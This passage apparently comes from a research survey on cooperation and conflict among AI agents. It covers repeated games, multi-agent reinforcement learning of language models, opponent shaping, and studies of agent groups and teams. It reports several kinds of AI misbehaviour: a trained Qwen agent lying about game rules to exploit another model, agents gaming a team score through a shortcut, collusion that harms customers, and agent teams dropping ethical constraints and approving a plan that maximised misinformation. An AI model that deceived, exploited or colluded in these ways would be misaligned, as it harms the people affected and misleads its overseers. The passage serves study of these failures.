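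These agents may serve their principals perfectly. The firms earn more than they would in competition, and the harm falls on customers, who are not players in the game. Conitzer and Oesterheld therefore note, as a caveat to their research programme on cooperation, that we generally want firms to compete and that some AI safety proposals also rely on AI systems competing with each other.

### Sudden collapse in networks

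Punishment deters less if it comes late. Suppose an agent can defect for k rounds before its partners find out and start to defect in return. It then gets 4 instead of 3 for k rounds and 1 in every round after that. Cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4(1 − γᵏ) + γᵏ, or γᵏ ≥ 1/3. The minimum γ is 1/3 for a delay of one round, the same as for the grim trigger, and rises to 0.58 for two rounds, 0.80 for five and 0.90 for ten.

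Such delays arise when agents see only what their immediate neighbours do and hear about everyone else second-hand. Kinateder (2006), in *Repeated Games Played in a Network*, shows that a folk theorem still holds if agents report truthfully, although agents who are not patient enough may have fewer equilibria. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (2025) instead considers agents that falsely accuse a neighbour of defecting to get the reward that punishers receive afterwards, so the agents need a protocol that is reliable despite false reports.

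Moon and Conitzer, in *Maximal Cooperation in Repeated Games on Social Networks*, studied how much cooperation a network can sustain when news travels with a delay. They proved that there is a single largest set of agents that can cooperate forever in equilibrium, and gave an efficient algorithm for finding it. They applied the algorithm to random networks while varying the discount factor and the value of cooperation. As these values changed gradually, the largest cooperating set went abruptly from all the agents to none, with hardly any cases where only some of the agents could cooperate.

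One likely reason is that each agent's incentive to cooperate depends on its neighbours continuing to cooperate. If one agent can no longer be trusted to cooperate, its neighbours have less future cooperation to lose by defecting. Some of them then defect too, which gives their own neighbours less reason to cooperate.

Moon and Conitzer computed equilibria and did not train any learners, so their result describes the most cooperation possible. Learners could cooperate less, even where full cooperation is an equilibrium. In Moon and Conitzer's experiments, agents in sufficiently large networks always had an incentive to carry out the punishments, so their threats were credible. Conitzer and Oesterheld nevertheless regard repetition as a brittle basis for cooperation. Every agent can cooperate on the favourable side of the threshold, so a developer who sees full cooperation can't tell from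 that alone how small a change would end it.

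## Training language models on their own reward

The Q-learners in the previous sections started with only their initial estimates, but language models start with habits learned from human writing and from later training that made them helpful and polite. They might therefore keep cooperating where a learner without these habits would come to defect. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that these habits did not survive reinforcement learning that rewarded each agent only for its own payoff, in any of the three games they tried.

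### How the training works

Piche and colleagues adapted group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for training language models. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat the better ones. In the multi-agent version, one model plays both sides of a two-player game, under the names Alice and Bob. Each training step has four parts:

1. The program sets up a batch of games. Each has its own random seed, which fixes everything the game leaves to chance. The model plays every game several times from start to finish.
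2. For each round, the program adds up Alice's payoffs from that round to the end of the game, discounting later ones.
3. It subtracts the average of the same sum in the other plays of that game. The result is Alice's *advantage*, which measures how much better than usual things went for her from that round on.
4. It raises the probability of everything Alice wrote in that round if her advantage is positive, and lowers it if her advantage is negative. It then does the same for Bob, using Bob's payoffs.

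If Alice's sums for a round are 26, 20, 20 and 20 in four plays, her advantages are 6, −2, −2 and −2, and the model becomes more likely to write what she wrote in the first play.

In own-utility learning, a move that raises Alice's payoff by 5 and lowers Bob's by 50 counts in Alice's favour, because her advantage doesn't include Bob's payoffs.

### The three games

The first game is a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Language models' training data probably includes descriptions of this game, so Piche and colleagues never named it and called the actions A and B.

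In each round of *Split No-Comm*, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each type of item is worth either 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player states how many of each item it wants. If their requests for an item total more than ten, they share the ten in proportion to what they requested.

Suppose that Alice values hats at 10 and the rest at 1, while Bob values books at 10 and the rest at 1. If Alice takes the hats, Bob takes the books and they share the balls, each gets 105. If both ask for everything, each gets half, which is worth 60. Averaged over the possible values, cooperation yields 127.5 per round, compared with 82.5 for greed.

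*Trust-and-Split* adds conversation to a game about dividing ten coins. In each round, each player first receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, in which it can lie about its hand or tell the truth, and then both state how many coins they want. The program reveals the hands and requests before the next round, so a player who was lied to can find out and retaliate.

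Each player averages 50 per round if both are honest and the winner takes all ten coins, but only 27.5 if both always ask for ten. A player who asks for ten with a losing hand gains 5 coins worth 1 each, while an opponent who also asks for ten loses 5 coins worth 10 each. Since a player has the losing hand half of the time, one who always asks for ten against an honest opponent gains an average of 2.5 per round, and the opponent loses 25.

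### What happened to cooperation

Piche and colleagues trained models with 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Rewards for every family ended at the greedy level in all three games.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models started above the greedy level of 1 and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly earned more than greedy players would, then fell back, while the Llama and Gemma models started below the greedy level and rose to it. For these two families, training replaced poor play with greedy play rather than destroying successful cooperation.

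By the end, the agents in Split No-Comm asked for the maximum of every item, including the ones they valued less. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

A likely reason is that the models did not reliably punish defection at the start. Without punishment, defecting earns a higher reward in every round, just as it does when the game is played once. Plays with more defection therefore get positive advantages, and the model defects more often.

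Reasoning agents would also defect throughout if they knew the game ended after ten rounds. But Piche and colleagues found no difference when they randomized the number of rounds. With these payoffs, the grim trigger is an equilibrium for any discount factor of at least 1/2, and training used 0.9. The models therefore seem to have settled into the worst equilibrium even though a good one was available.

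In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) independently found the same result with a different training method, PPO. They trained two agents built on Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, to maximise their own returns in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Both learned to defect and averaged a reward of 1 per round.

All these experiments had two players and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen model. They trained the model on one game at a time, so they don't show what would happen if such games were a small part of broader training. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Piche and colleagues used no penalty for departing from the original model, and in the other games they used only a slight one. A stronger penalty might have preserved more of the model's original behavior.

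The rewards also came from the rules of the game, not from anyone's wishes. In Split No-Comm, the prompt told each player to maximise its own points. A person whose agent divided real goods might object to its greed, and a reward based on that person's judgement would then differ from the game's. The experiments show what happens to agents whose principal wants only points.

### Exploiting a more cooperative model

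An agent trained this way can do well against a partner that keeps cooperating. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model whose weights stayed fixed. The Qwen agent did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more at GPT-OSS-120B's expense, and the gap kept growing.

Some of the agent's gains came from lying about the rules. When it had scissors and GPT-OSS-120B had rock, the agent would claim that scissors beat rock, that it therefore valued the coins more, and that GPT-OSS-120B should ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In the conversation that Piche and colleagues reproduce, GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning dealt with arithmetic and did not address whether its partner might be deceiving it.

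In self-play, the agents lost nothing by being honest about their hands, because both sides asked for everything regardless of what the other had written. But against a partner that acted on the messages, an agent earned more reward by lying.

A similar agent learned to exploit GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though Piche and colleagues ran that experiment only once. Both opponents date from 2025 and used low reasoning effort, so the result may not hold for newer models or for the same models at higher reasoning effort. It still shows that a developer can't rely on a fixed model's tendency to cooperate to protect its user from an agent that trains against it.

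### Rewarding the sum

The simplest remedy is to reward each agent with the sum of both players' payoffs. This gives the agents a shared goal and changes only step 2 of the training. In Trust-and-Split, agents trained on the sum averaged 49.9 when playing each other, almost the maximum of 50.

When Piche and colleagues paired sum-trained agents with greedy agents, which were trained on their own reward, the sum-trained agents got 17.5 and the greedy agents got 50.6. The sum-trained agents would have done better by being greedy too, since two greedy agents get 27.5 each. They had learned to give each coin to whichever agent valued it more, but their training had not taught them to stop when the other agent did not reciprocate.

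Two developers who choose between these training methods are themselves in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets a higher reward by training its agent on its own reward, whatever the other does. If the other developer's agent doesn't cooperate, the reward per round rises from 17.5 to 27.5. If it does cooperate, the reward rises by only 0.7, from 49.9 to 50.6, but the other developer's reward falls by 32.4.

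*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) had found the same weakness in small networks that played a related negotiation game. Agents trained on the sum of all agents' rewards did well together, but agents trained on their own reward exploited them.

### Learning that takes the other's learning into account

*Opponent shaping* is meant to make agents cooperate without giving up their own interests. An agent trained this way takes into account how its own behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The idea goes back to *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen et al., 2017), which introduced a method called LOLA.

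Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine the two agents' behaviour, and V₁ and V₂ their expected returns. An ordinary learner uses gradient ascent to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent instead raises V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the step that the other agent is about to take to raise its own return. This adds a second term to the direction of change:

∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

Here η is the size of the other agent's learning step. The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the first agent gains when the other changes its behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how the first agent's behaviour changes the direction in which the other learns.

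The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, shows the effect in a simplified calculation. Suppose Bob cooperates with probability q in every round. Alice cooperates with probability a after Bob has cooperated and with probability b after he has defected. Cooperating always costs an agent 1 and gives the other 3, so over many rounds Bob averages

1 + 3[qa + (1 − q)b] − q.

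Bob's payoff rises with q if a − b is greater than 1/3. He therefore learns to cooperate if Alice's probability of cooperating is higher by more than 1/3 after he cooperates than after he defects.

An ordinary learner in Alice's place would reduce both a and b, because each act of cooperation lowers her payoff by 1 and she ignores the effect on Bob. If q is 0.5, the slope of her payoff is −0.5 for both. LOLA adds the effect on Bob's next step. If a and b start out equal and η is 0.1, this adds 0.9 to the slope for a and subtracts 0.9 from the slope for b, giving totals of +0.4 and −1.4. Alice therefore moves towards tit for tat, becoming more willing to cooperate after Bob cooperates and much less willing after he defects.

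If Alice couldn't remember Bob's last move, a and b would be equal, so the two effects would cancel. LOLA therefore makes no difference in a Prisoner's Dilemma without memory.

In 50 training runs on the repeated game, Foerster and colleagues found that ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting against each other, while pairs of LOLA agents learned tit for tat. In a tournament against other learning methods, LOLA had the highest average return. An agent paired with an ordinary learner also gained by switching to LOLA, so a developer has a selfish reason to adopt it.

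LOLA assumes that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) describes such agents as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other without having to adapt to being shaped. LOLA also requires too much computation for language models. Piche and colleagues note that the computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

Shaping does not have to be benevolent, either. Garcia Segura and colleagues built a version for language models in which one agent, the shaper, updates only after five episodes of 20 rounds each, while the other updates after every episode. The shaper's reward is its total over all five episodes, so it can profit from influencing what the other agent learns. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper led the other agent into an outcome where the shaper could exploit it. In games where the players' interests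 mostly agreed, shaping improved the results for both.

### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues found a much cheaper way to shape opponents. *Advantage Alignment* keeps the ordinary training procedure and replaces the agent's advantage in each round t with

A₁(t) + βγ × P₁(t) × A₂(t),

where

P₁(t) = γA₁(t − 1) + γ²A₁(t − 2) + …

A₁(t) is the agent's own advantage, and using it alone gives ordinary own-utility learning. A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage in the same round, which indicates whether the round was good for that agent. P₁(t) is the sum of the agent's own past advantages, with more weight on recent ones, so it measures how well the agent has been doing lately. As before, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the strength of the added term.

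Suppose cooperating has an advantage of −1 for the agent and 3 for the other, with β = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. If things have been going well and P₁ is 2, the adjusted advantage is −1 + 0.45 × 2 × 3 = 1.7, and training makes cooperation more likely. If things have been going badly and P₁ is −2, the adjusted advantage is −3.7, and training makes cooperation less likely. The agent learns to help the other after good treatment and to stop after bad treatment.

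The formula follows from two assumptions. Every agent learns to maximise its own return, and the other agent chooses actions more often the more it expects to gain from them. An agent can then influence the other's choices by changing how much the other expects to gain from each action. Duque and colleagues prove that LOLA's extra term has a similar form, under certain conditions on how the agents' behaviour depends on their parameters.

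They also prove that the added term is zero if the agents are already in a Nash equilibrium. Under Advantage Alignment, two agents that always defect would therefore have no reason to stop. The method can only make agents that start outside that equilibrium more likely to reach a good one.

With small networks, the method produced behaviour close to tit for tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. It also worked with more than two players, as in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples that grow back only if other apples remain nearby. Duque and colleagues tested groups of five trained agents with two exploiters. Their best agent scored 1.63 on a scale where random play scores 0, while the best of the other methods scored 0.94. They picked this agent from ten training runs, so a typical run may do worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives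 the formula for any number of agents, which sums the term over all the other agents.

### What it did for language models

Piche and colleagues combined Advantage Alignment with multi-agent GRPO and trained the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. In some of the games, the model played against earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to handle only its latest habits. They then removed one component at a time, with three training runs for each version. The table shows the average reward per round when the trained agents played each other:

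| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both players cooperate** | 3 | 127.5 | 50 |
| **Full method** | 2.96 | 111.4 | 41.3 |
| **Without earlier versions as opponents** | 2.84 | 82.7 | 42.1 |
| **Without comparing plays of the same game** | 2.96 | 108.3 | 27.0 |
| **Without the Advantage Alignment term** | 1.0 | 83.5 | 29.0 |
| **Both players greedy** | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |

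Without the added term, cooperation disappeared in every game. In Split No-Comm, the agents also needed older opponents, and in Trust-and-Split, they also needed the comparison between plays that started from the same hands.

The full method did not always work. Out of eight runs per game, one Prisoner's Dilemma run was unstable, and two runs in each of the other games ended in greed. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another model with 7 billion parameters, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text. If the strength β is too large, an agent can also increase the added term by making its own advantages negative, because the product of two negative numbers is positive.

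In Trust-and-Split, Piche and colleagues also paired agents from all three training methods. Each cell gives the average reward of the agent in the row:

| | Against own reward | Against sum of rewards | Against Advantage Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Own reward** | 27.5 | 50.6 | 30.0 |
| **Sum of rewards** | 17.5 | 49.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment** | 26.2 | 44.9 | 41.6 |

If we treat this table as a game between two developers, it has two equilibria in which neither randomises. Both use Advantage Alignment in one, and both train on their own reward in the other. If the other developer uses Advantage Alignment, using it too yields 41.6 instead of 30.0. If the other trains on its own reward, doing the same is better by only 1.3. A developer choosing between these two methods should therefore prefer Advantage Alignment if the chance that the other uses it is more than about 10%. This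 is a rough estimate because the averages hide large differences between runs.

The table also shows that agents trained with Advantage Alignment are not altruistic. They took more than their share from the agents trained on the sum, getting 44.9 while those agents got 37.1.

An agent that trains against a fixed opponent can look for weaknesses that a single match would not reveal. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent on its own reward against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, the new agent failed to exploit them and learned to cooperate. Instructing an untrained model to play tit for tat worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

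The main practical obstacle is computing the term A₂(t), which requires the other agent's rewards. These are easy to get when a model trains against copies of itself, but two rival companies that wanted to train their agents together would have to share reward data, which could reveal what their customers want. After training, the agent no longer needs those rewards and acts only on what it sees in the game.

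### Related training studies from 2026

Other researchers have changed the reward instead of the learning rule. In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) used GRPO to train two models of roughly 4 billion parameters in five settings, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, auctions and negotiation. The reward was the agent's payoff minus penalties for being exploitable, colluding and harming outsiders. The models had first been trained to imitate expert play, which made them too cooperative and easier to exploit, and the GRPO training corrected this. The opponents followed scripts, so the study does not test whether two learning agents would make each other worse off.

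Arumugam and colleagues point out that if a social penalty added to GRPO is the same for every play in a group, the agent learns nothing from it, because the penalty cancels when the program subtracts the group's average. They report avoiding this by calculating the penalty for exploitability separately for each play. But the algorithm they print subtracts one shared penalty from all plays, which would still cancel, so it is unclear how much the penalties contributed.

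Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, studied agents that could either earn a small reward for their own work or give up reward to discover a danger that threatened another agent's decision. Malenfant automatically optimized the prompt of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, for a score that included the whole team's success. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the share of cases in which agents gave up reward to help fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

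The agents had found a shortcut, because the dangerous option always looked most valuable. When Malenfant changed which option was dangerous, team success fell to 12.5% in one version and 0% in another. The agents were not scored on their own individual payoffs, so this neither confirms nor contradicts the result of Piche and colleagues. But it suggests that even agents rewarded for collective success can stop making sacrifices to help each other if they can succeed without doing so.

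Changing all the agents at once avoids the problem in a different way. In Gallego's *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs that controlled all ten players in a larger version of the Gathering game. The models revised their programs after seeing the average reward per player and, in some versions of the experiment, measures such as equality. The best programs divided the apples by territory and did not attack. An attack that helps one player at another's expense can't raise the average, because every player runs the same code. Multi-agent GRPO also uses one model for all the players, but it credits each player's moves only with that player's own reward, so the model still learns to take from copies of itself.

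## Groups of language models that were not trained together

Most language models that interact in practice were trained separately to be helpful and avoid harm. Somebody other than their developers then puts several of them into the same negotiation, market or software project. Researchers have found many cases in which such groups do badly. Some of these groups fail because their agents lack information, plan poorly or misunderstand their task, and one agent acting differently may be enough to fix the problem. These cases differ from equilibrium failures like the one in the quality game, which no agent could fix alone.

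### High-stakes scenarios with known payoffs

The two kinds of failure are easiest to tell apart when the payoffs are known. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) built *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of 1,535 scenarios based on six two-player games in which each player has two choices. GPT-5.1 turned the risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists more than 1,600, into stories with payoffs between −10 and 10. In one story, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. The minister's ranking of the four outcomes makes this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

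Fifteen models, most of them from 2025, each played once against a copy of itself. The table shows how often they reached the outcome with the highest total payoff. The last column follows from the games' definitions, assuming the agents don't randomise.

| Game | Scenarios | Best outcome reached | Outcome that is bad for both | Is it an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 490 | 47% | Both defect | Yes |
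| **Stag Hunt** | 317 | 57% | Both play safe instead of trying for a larger joint gain | Yes |
| **Chicken** | 379 | 77% | Neither gives way | No |
| **Coordination** | 180 | 80% | They choose different options | No |
| **Battle of the Sexes** | 141 | 47% | They choose different options | No |
| **No Conflict** | 28 | 100% | None | |

Only the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, about half of the scenarios, have an equilibrium that is bad for both agents. In Chicken, Coordination and Battle of the Sexes, either agent could have avoided the bad outcome by changing its own choice. Some of these failures have little to do with incentives. In the Coordination scenarios, for example, shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 percentage points on average, because models tended to pick whichever option came first.

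In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 98% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 2% for Grok 4.1 Fast, with GPT-5.1 at 44%. The stories are in the first person, so the model advises a principal who has described what they want. A model that recommends speeding up serves the minister faithfully, just as the agents of the two charitable funds served their principals, while one that recommends limits gives up some of its principal's payoff with no guarantee that the rival's adviser will do the same. The figures therefore shouldn't be read as a ranking of alignment. When Cobben and colleagues paired different models, success was 6 points lower on average, and most of the loss fell on the most cooperative models.

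The models' choices also depended on how the game was presented. Adding numerical payoffs to the stories raised equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered welfare-maximising play by 10.6. Most of the change came from the GPT-5 models, Gemini 3 Flash and two small open models, while GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 Sonnet barely changed. When the models saw only the payoffs of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, without the stories, they chose the equilibrium action 91% of the time.

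The incentives were the same in every version, so the cooperation in the stories must have come from something other than the payoffs. A story about weapons mentions accidents and a frightened public, which a model may care about for their own sake. A bare table gives a model only the numbers to care about, and defecting is then the standard answer in game theory. The 91% figure is therefore weak evidence that the models are willing to harm people, but it does suggest that software that reduces a real conflict to a table of payoffs could remove their reason to cooperate.

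### Contributing to a common fund

A public goods game extends the Prisoner's Dilemma to larger groups. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used the same game the Q-learners played, in which each player keeps what it has or puts it into a common pool. In this version, the pool is doubled and split equally among four players. Each point contributed returns only half a point to the player who gave it, but all four would double their points if everyone contributed everything.

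Li and Shirado compared models that answer directly with models that reason at length first. In 100 single-round trials each, they contributed this often:

| Direct model | Contributed | Reasoning model | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 23 | DeepSeek R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking | 93 |

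Reasoning seems to reduce cooperation, though models such as GPT-4o and o1 may also differ in other ways. When Li and Shirado made GPT-4o itself work through 15 steps before choosing, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%.

Groups also played for ten rounds without knowing the number in advance. Four copies of GPT-4o earned 3,932 points on average, and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too. Within a single round, the all-o1 group's result is an equilibrium failure in the strict sense, because a copy of o1 that contributed alone would lose half of what it put in.

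Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave the agents a way to enforce cooperation in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds, starting each round with 20 tokens to keep or contribute. The program multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided the result equally. The agents could join a group that allowed sanctions, in which a member could spend one token to raise another member's payoff by 1 or lower it by 3. Each agent had a separate budget of 20 tokens for sanctions. Including that budget, an agent ends a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributes everything and 40 if nobody contributes. Contributing nothing is the equilibrium of a single round.

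Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, about as much as people contributed in an earlier experiment with the same design. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and its contributions eventually fell to zero, the equilibrium level. Its explanations included the observation that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff.

Other reasoning models failed in ways that the equilibrium doesn't explain. At low and medium effort, o3-mini contributed around 10 tokens whatever happened. At high effort it contributed 12.6 but ended up with only 37 tokens per round, fewer than if nobody had contributed. Under the game's rules, contributions of that size should have left each agent with about 47.5, so the agents must have lost more than 10 tokens each per round by punishing one another. This outcome was worse than the equilibrium, and it wasn't an equilibrium itself,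 because within a round an agent that stopped punishing would have kept the tokens it was spending on punishment. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues could afford only one run at this setting.

These models are now old, and later results don't support a simple rule that reasoning makes models selfish. Cobben and colleagues found no steady relationship between a model's capability and the welfare it achieved. They also analysed the written reasoning of four models, including Claude 4.5 Opus, the most cooperative in their Prisoner's Dilemmas. Arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points more common before bad outcomes than before the best ones, and arguments about total welfare were 21 points less common. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the pattern fits the idea that reasoning helps a model pursue its goal more effectively, and that this leads to defection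 only if the goal is its own payoff.

### Draining a shared energy reserve

An agent that keeps its tokens gains immediately, and the others lose. With a resource that grows back, an agent that takes too much also reduces its own future supply. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a resource in 180 runs, each with four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3. Each copy managed one user's electricity and was told to keep the supply going throughout the run. It needed 10 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a night and had 7.25 kWh left over from the day, so it had to get the other 2.75 kWh elsewhere, for example from a shared reserve. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know that the run would end after 24 rounds.

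Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave four agents a shared energy reserve that could hold 60 kWh and regrew fastest when half full. The agents together needed 11 kWh per round, and the experiment varied the reserve's peak regrowth. When peak regrowth was at least 11 kWh, the reserve almost always stayed at least half full. When it was 10 kWh, every model took too much. At 9.17 kWh, 29 of 30 runs at low reasoning effort drained the reserve almost completely, and the agents then had to rely on costly grid power. If wear on the storage is ignored, the agents could have kept the reserve half full by each taking about 0.46 kWh less per round than it needed.

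To test whether self-interest explains this, the researchers calculated what ideal agents would do. A planner maximising service to all four users preserves the reserve, so the loss was avoidable. The researchers also searched for an approximate equilibrium between agents that each care only about their own user. These selfish agents also preserve the reserve at a discount factor of 0.95, and drain it only when they are less patient. At a discount factor of 0.90 and the lowest regrowth, the reserve is on average 58% below the half-full level, compared with 39% to 58% for the language models.

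Self-interest alone therefore can't explain the loss, unless the models also cared little about later rounds, which would conflict with their instructions. They may have planned badly, misunderstood the regrowth or failed to anticipate each other, and Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't separate these causes. More reasoning should help with such mistakes, and high reasoning effort did cut Gemini's average shortfall from 46% to 10%, but it made no clear difference to the other two models.

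The calculation also doesn't rule out that draining the reserve was an equilibrium, because it covered only strategies in which an agent always contributes, requests and saves the same fractions. If three agents are going to empty the reserve anyway, restraint by the fourth mostly leaves more for them. A more direct test would replay three agents' recorded choices and check whether the fourth could serve its own user better by taking less.

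### Companies and software teams made of agents

In many commercial systems, each agent has a role, but all work on one product and have no separate payoffs. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared such groups with a single agent built on the same model. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, and the main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

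They set 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. In ten, a consultancy of agents exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. These ten tasks were based on conduct that American regulators had penalised, such as discrimination by a lender. In the other two, a team of agents wrote software. One program recommended news articles, and the false articles attracted more views. The other decided, on a tight budget, which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

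The groups did better for the business but worse on ethics. On a scale from 1 to 7 based on Anthropic's published constitution for its models, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than groups. Single agents refused more often, but a gap of 2.27 points remained with all refusals excluded. Human raters, who didn't know which proposals came from groups, gave groups 0.38 and single agents 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

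The transcripts suggest several causes. Managers split up the work, and ethical constraints they left out of an assignment tended to disappear. Agents with broad roles raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who objected and then stopped writing to them. Reviewers in the software teams often ran the existing tests and approved the work. In one run, an agent whose own algorithm was more balanced approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

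The gap depended on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it nearly disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks, but not in the news task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. However, GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics when working alone, and GPT-5 mini had trouble following the instructions for working in a group.

### When nobody checks the whole system

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the gap using versions of the same tasks. Each of their software teams had one manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. In the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and sending one home cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. This was impossible with the test data, because catching that many cases required treating at least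 27 of the 100 patients, which brought the average to at least $1,445.

With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. In the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An operator therefore can't predict how a team of copies of a model will behave on one task from how the model behaves alone or how the team behaves on another task.

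Srinivasan and colleagues found *diffusion of responsibility* in teams of agents, an effect psychologists have observed in bystanders who each assume that somebody else will help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program as a whole, so they discovered its dangers less often, and they were less likely to fix the dangers they did discover. Averaged over the models, the sepsis gap was 24 points. It shrank to 4 after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, so these three behaviours account for 84% of the gap. The link was much weaker in the news task and held consistently only for Opus 4.7.

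The adjustment alone doesn't prove cause and effect. A language model judged from the transcripts whether agents had done these things, and it knew each run's result, which could have influenced its judgement even though it was told not to let that happen. In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) recommend the stronger method of changing one rule of interaction at a time and seeing whether the collective failure changes. Srinivasan and colleagues also did this in the sepsis task, where they had the manager make one of the eight coders responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any file. On average, this raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points, slightly more than replacing the team with a single agent did. The effect was uneven with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1.

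When the manager also wrote a safety specification for everyone, the improvement became more reliable and rose to 32 points. The specification didn't lead the coders to test more, so it seems to have worked differently, by making them more cautious. Group chats and reviews by other agents didn't reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

### Why this differs from undercutting

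In the quality game, a single agent that controlled both parts of the service would do better than two, since it would have no rival to undercut. Comparing a group with a single agent therefore doesn't distinguish that game's failures from these, but changing one member's behaviour does. Such a change achieves nothing in the quality game's equilibrium, whereas in the sepsis teams, giving one coder responsibility for the whole program was usually enough to bring the result close to a single agent's. The ordinary coders already had tools for editing files in the shared workspace, so the new role mainly changed what the agent treated as its job.

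Dropped constraints also have a different remedy from harmful equilibria. Once somebody tells a coder about the missing requirement that the program catch nearly every case, it can correct its work. The two agents in the quality game already have the payoffs, so telling them again would change nothing.

The results of these teams are also not clearly Pareto-dominated. A program that treats fewer patients misses more sepsis but costs less, so the teams gave up safety for savings. That trade is bad by the single agent's standard, but it serves the business goal.

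Diffused responsibility can become an equilibrium if an agent loses something by checking. Suppose every agent wants a safe result, but an agent that checks loses a tenth of what it gains from one. There is then an equilibrium in which each agent checks only some of the time and otherwise relies on the others. It isn't an equilibrium for nobody ever to check, because any agent would gain by checking. In the equilibrium where agents sometimes check, nobody checks in 1% of cases with two agents and in 7.5% with nine, while a single agent would always check. For nobody to check in half of all cases with nine agents, the loss would have to be more than half of the gain, and the sepsis task didn't penalize agents for checking. A more likely explanation, suggested by Srinivasan and colleagues, is that training teaches models to keep to their assignments. This is often sensible, since an agent that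 goes beyond its assignment can do damage too.

### Whether the individual agents were aligned

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reviews several studies of groups, including the one by Shen and colleagues. Großmann cautions that the studies use different notions of alignment. None of them establishes that the individual agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. He also argues that a harmful outcome alone can't show that an agent was misaligned, because the standard for alignment has to be fixed in advance.

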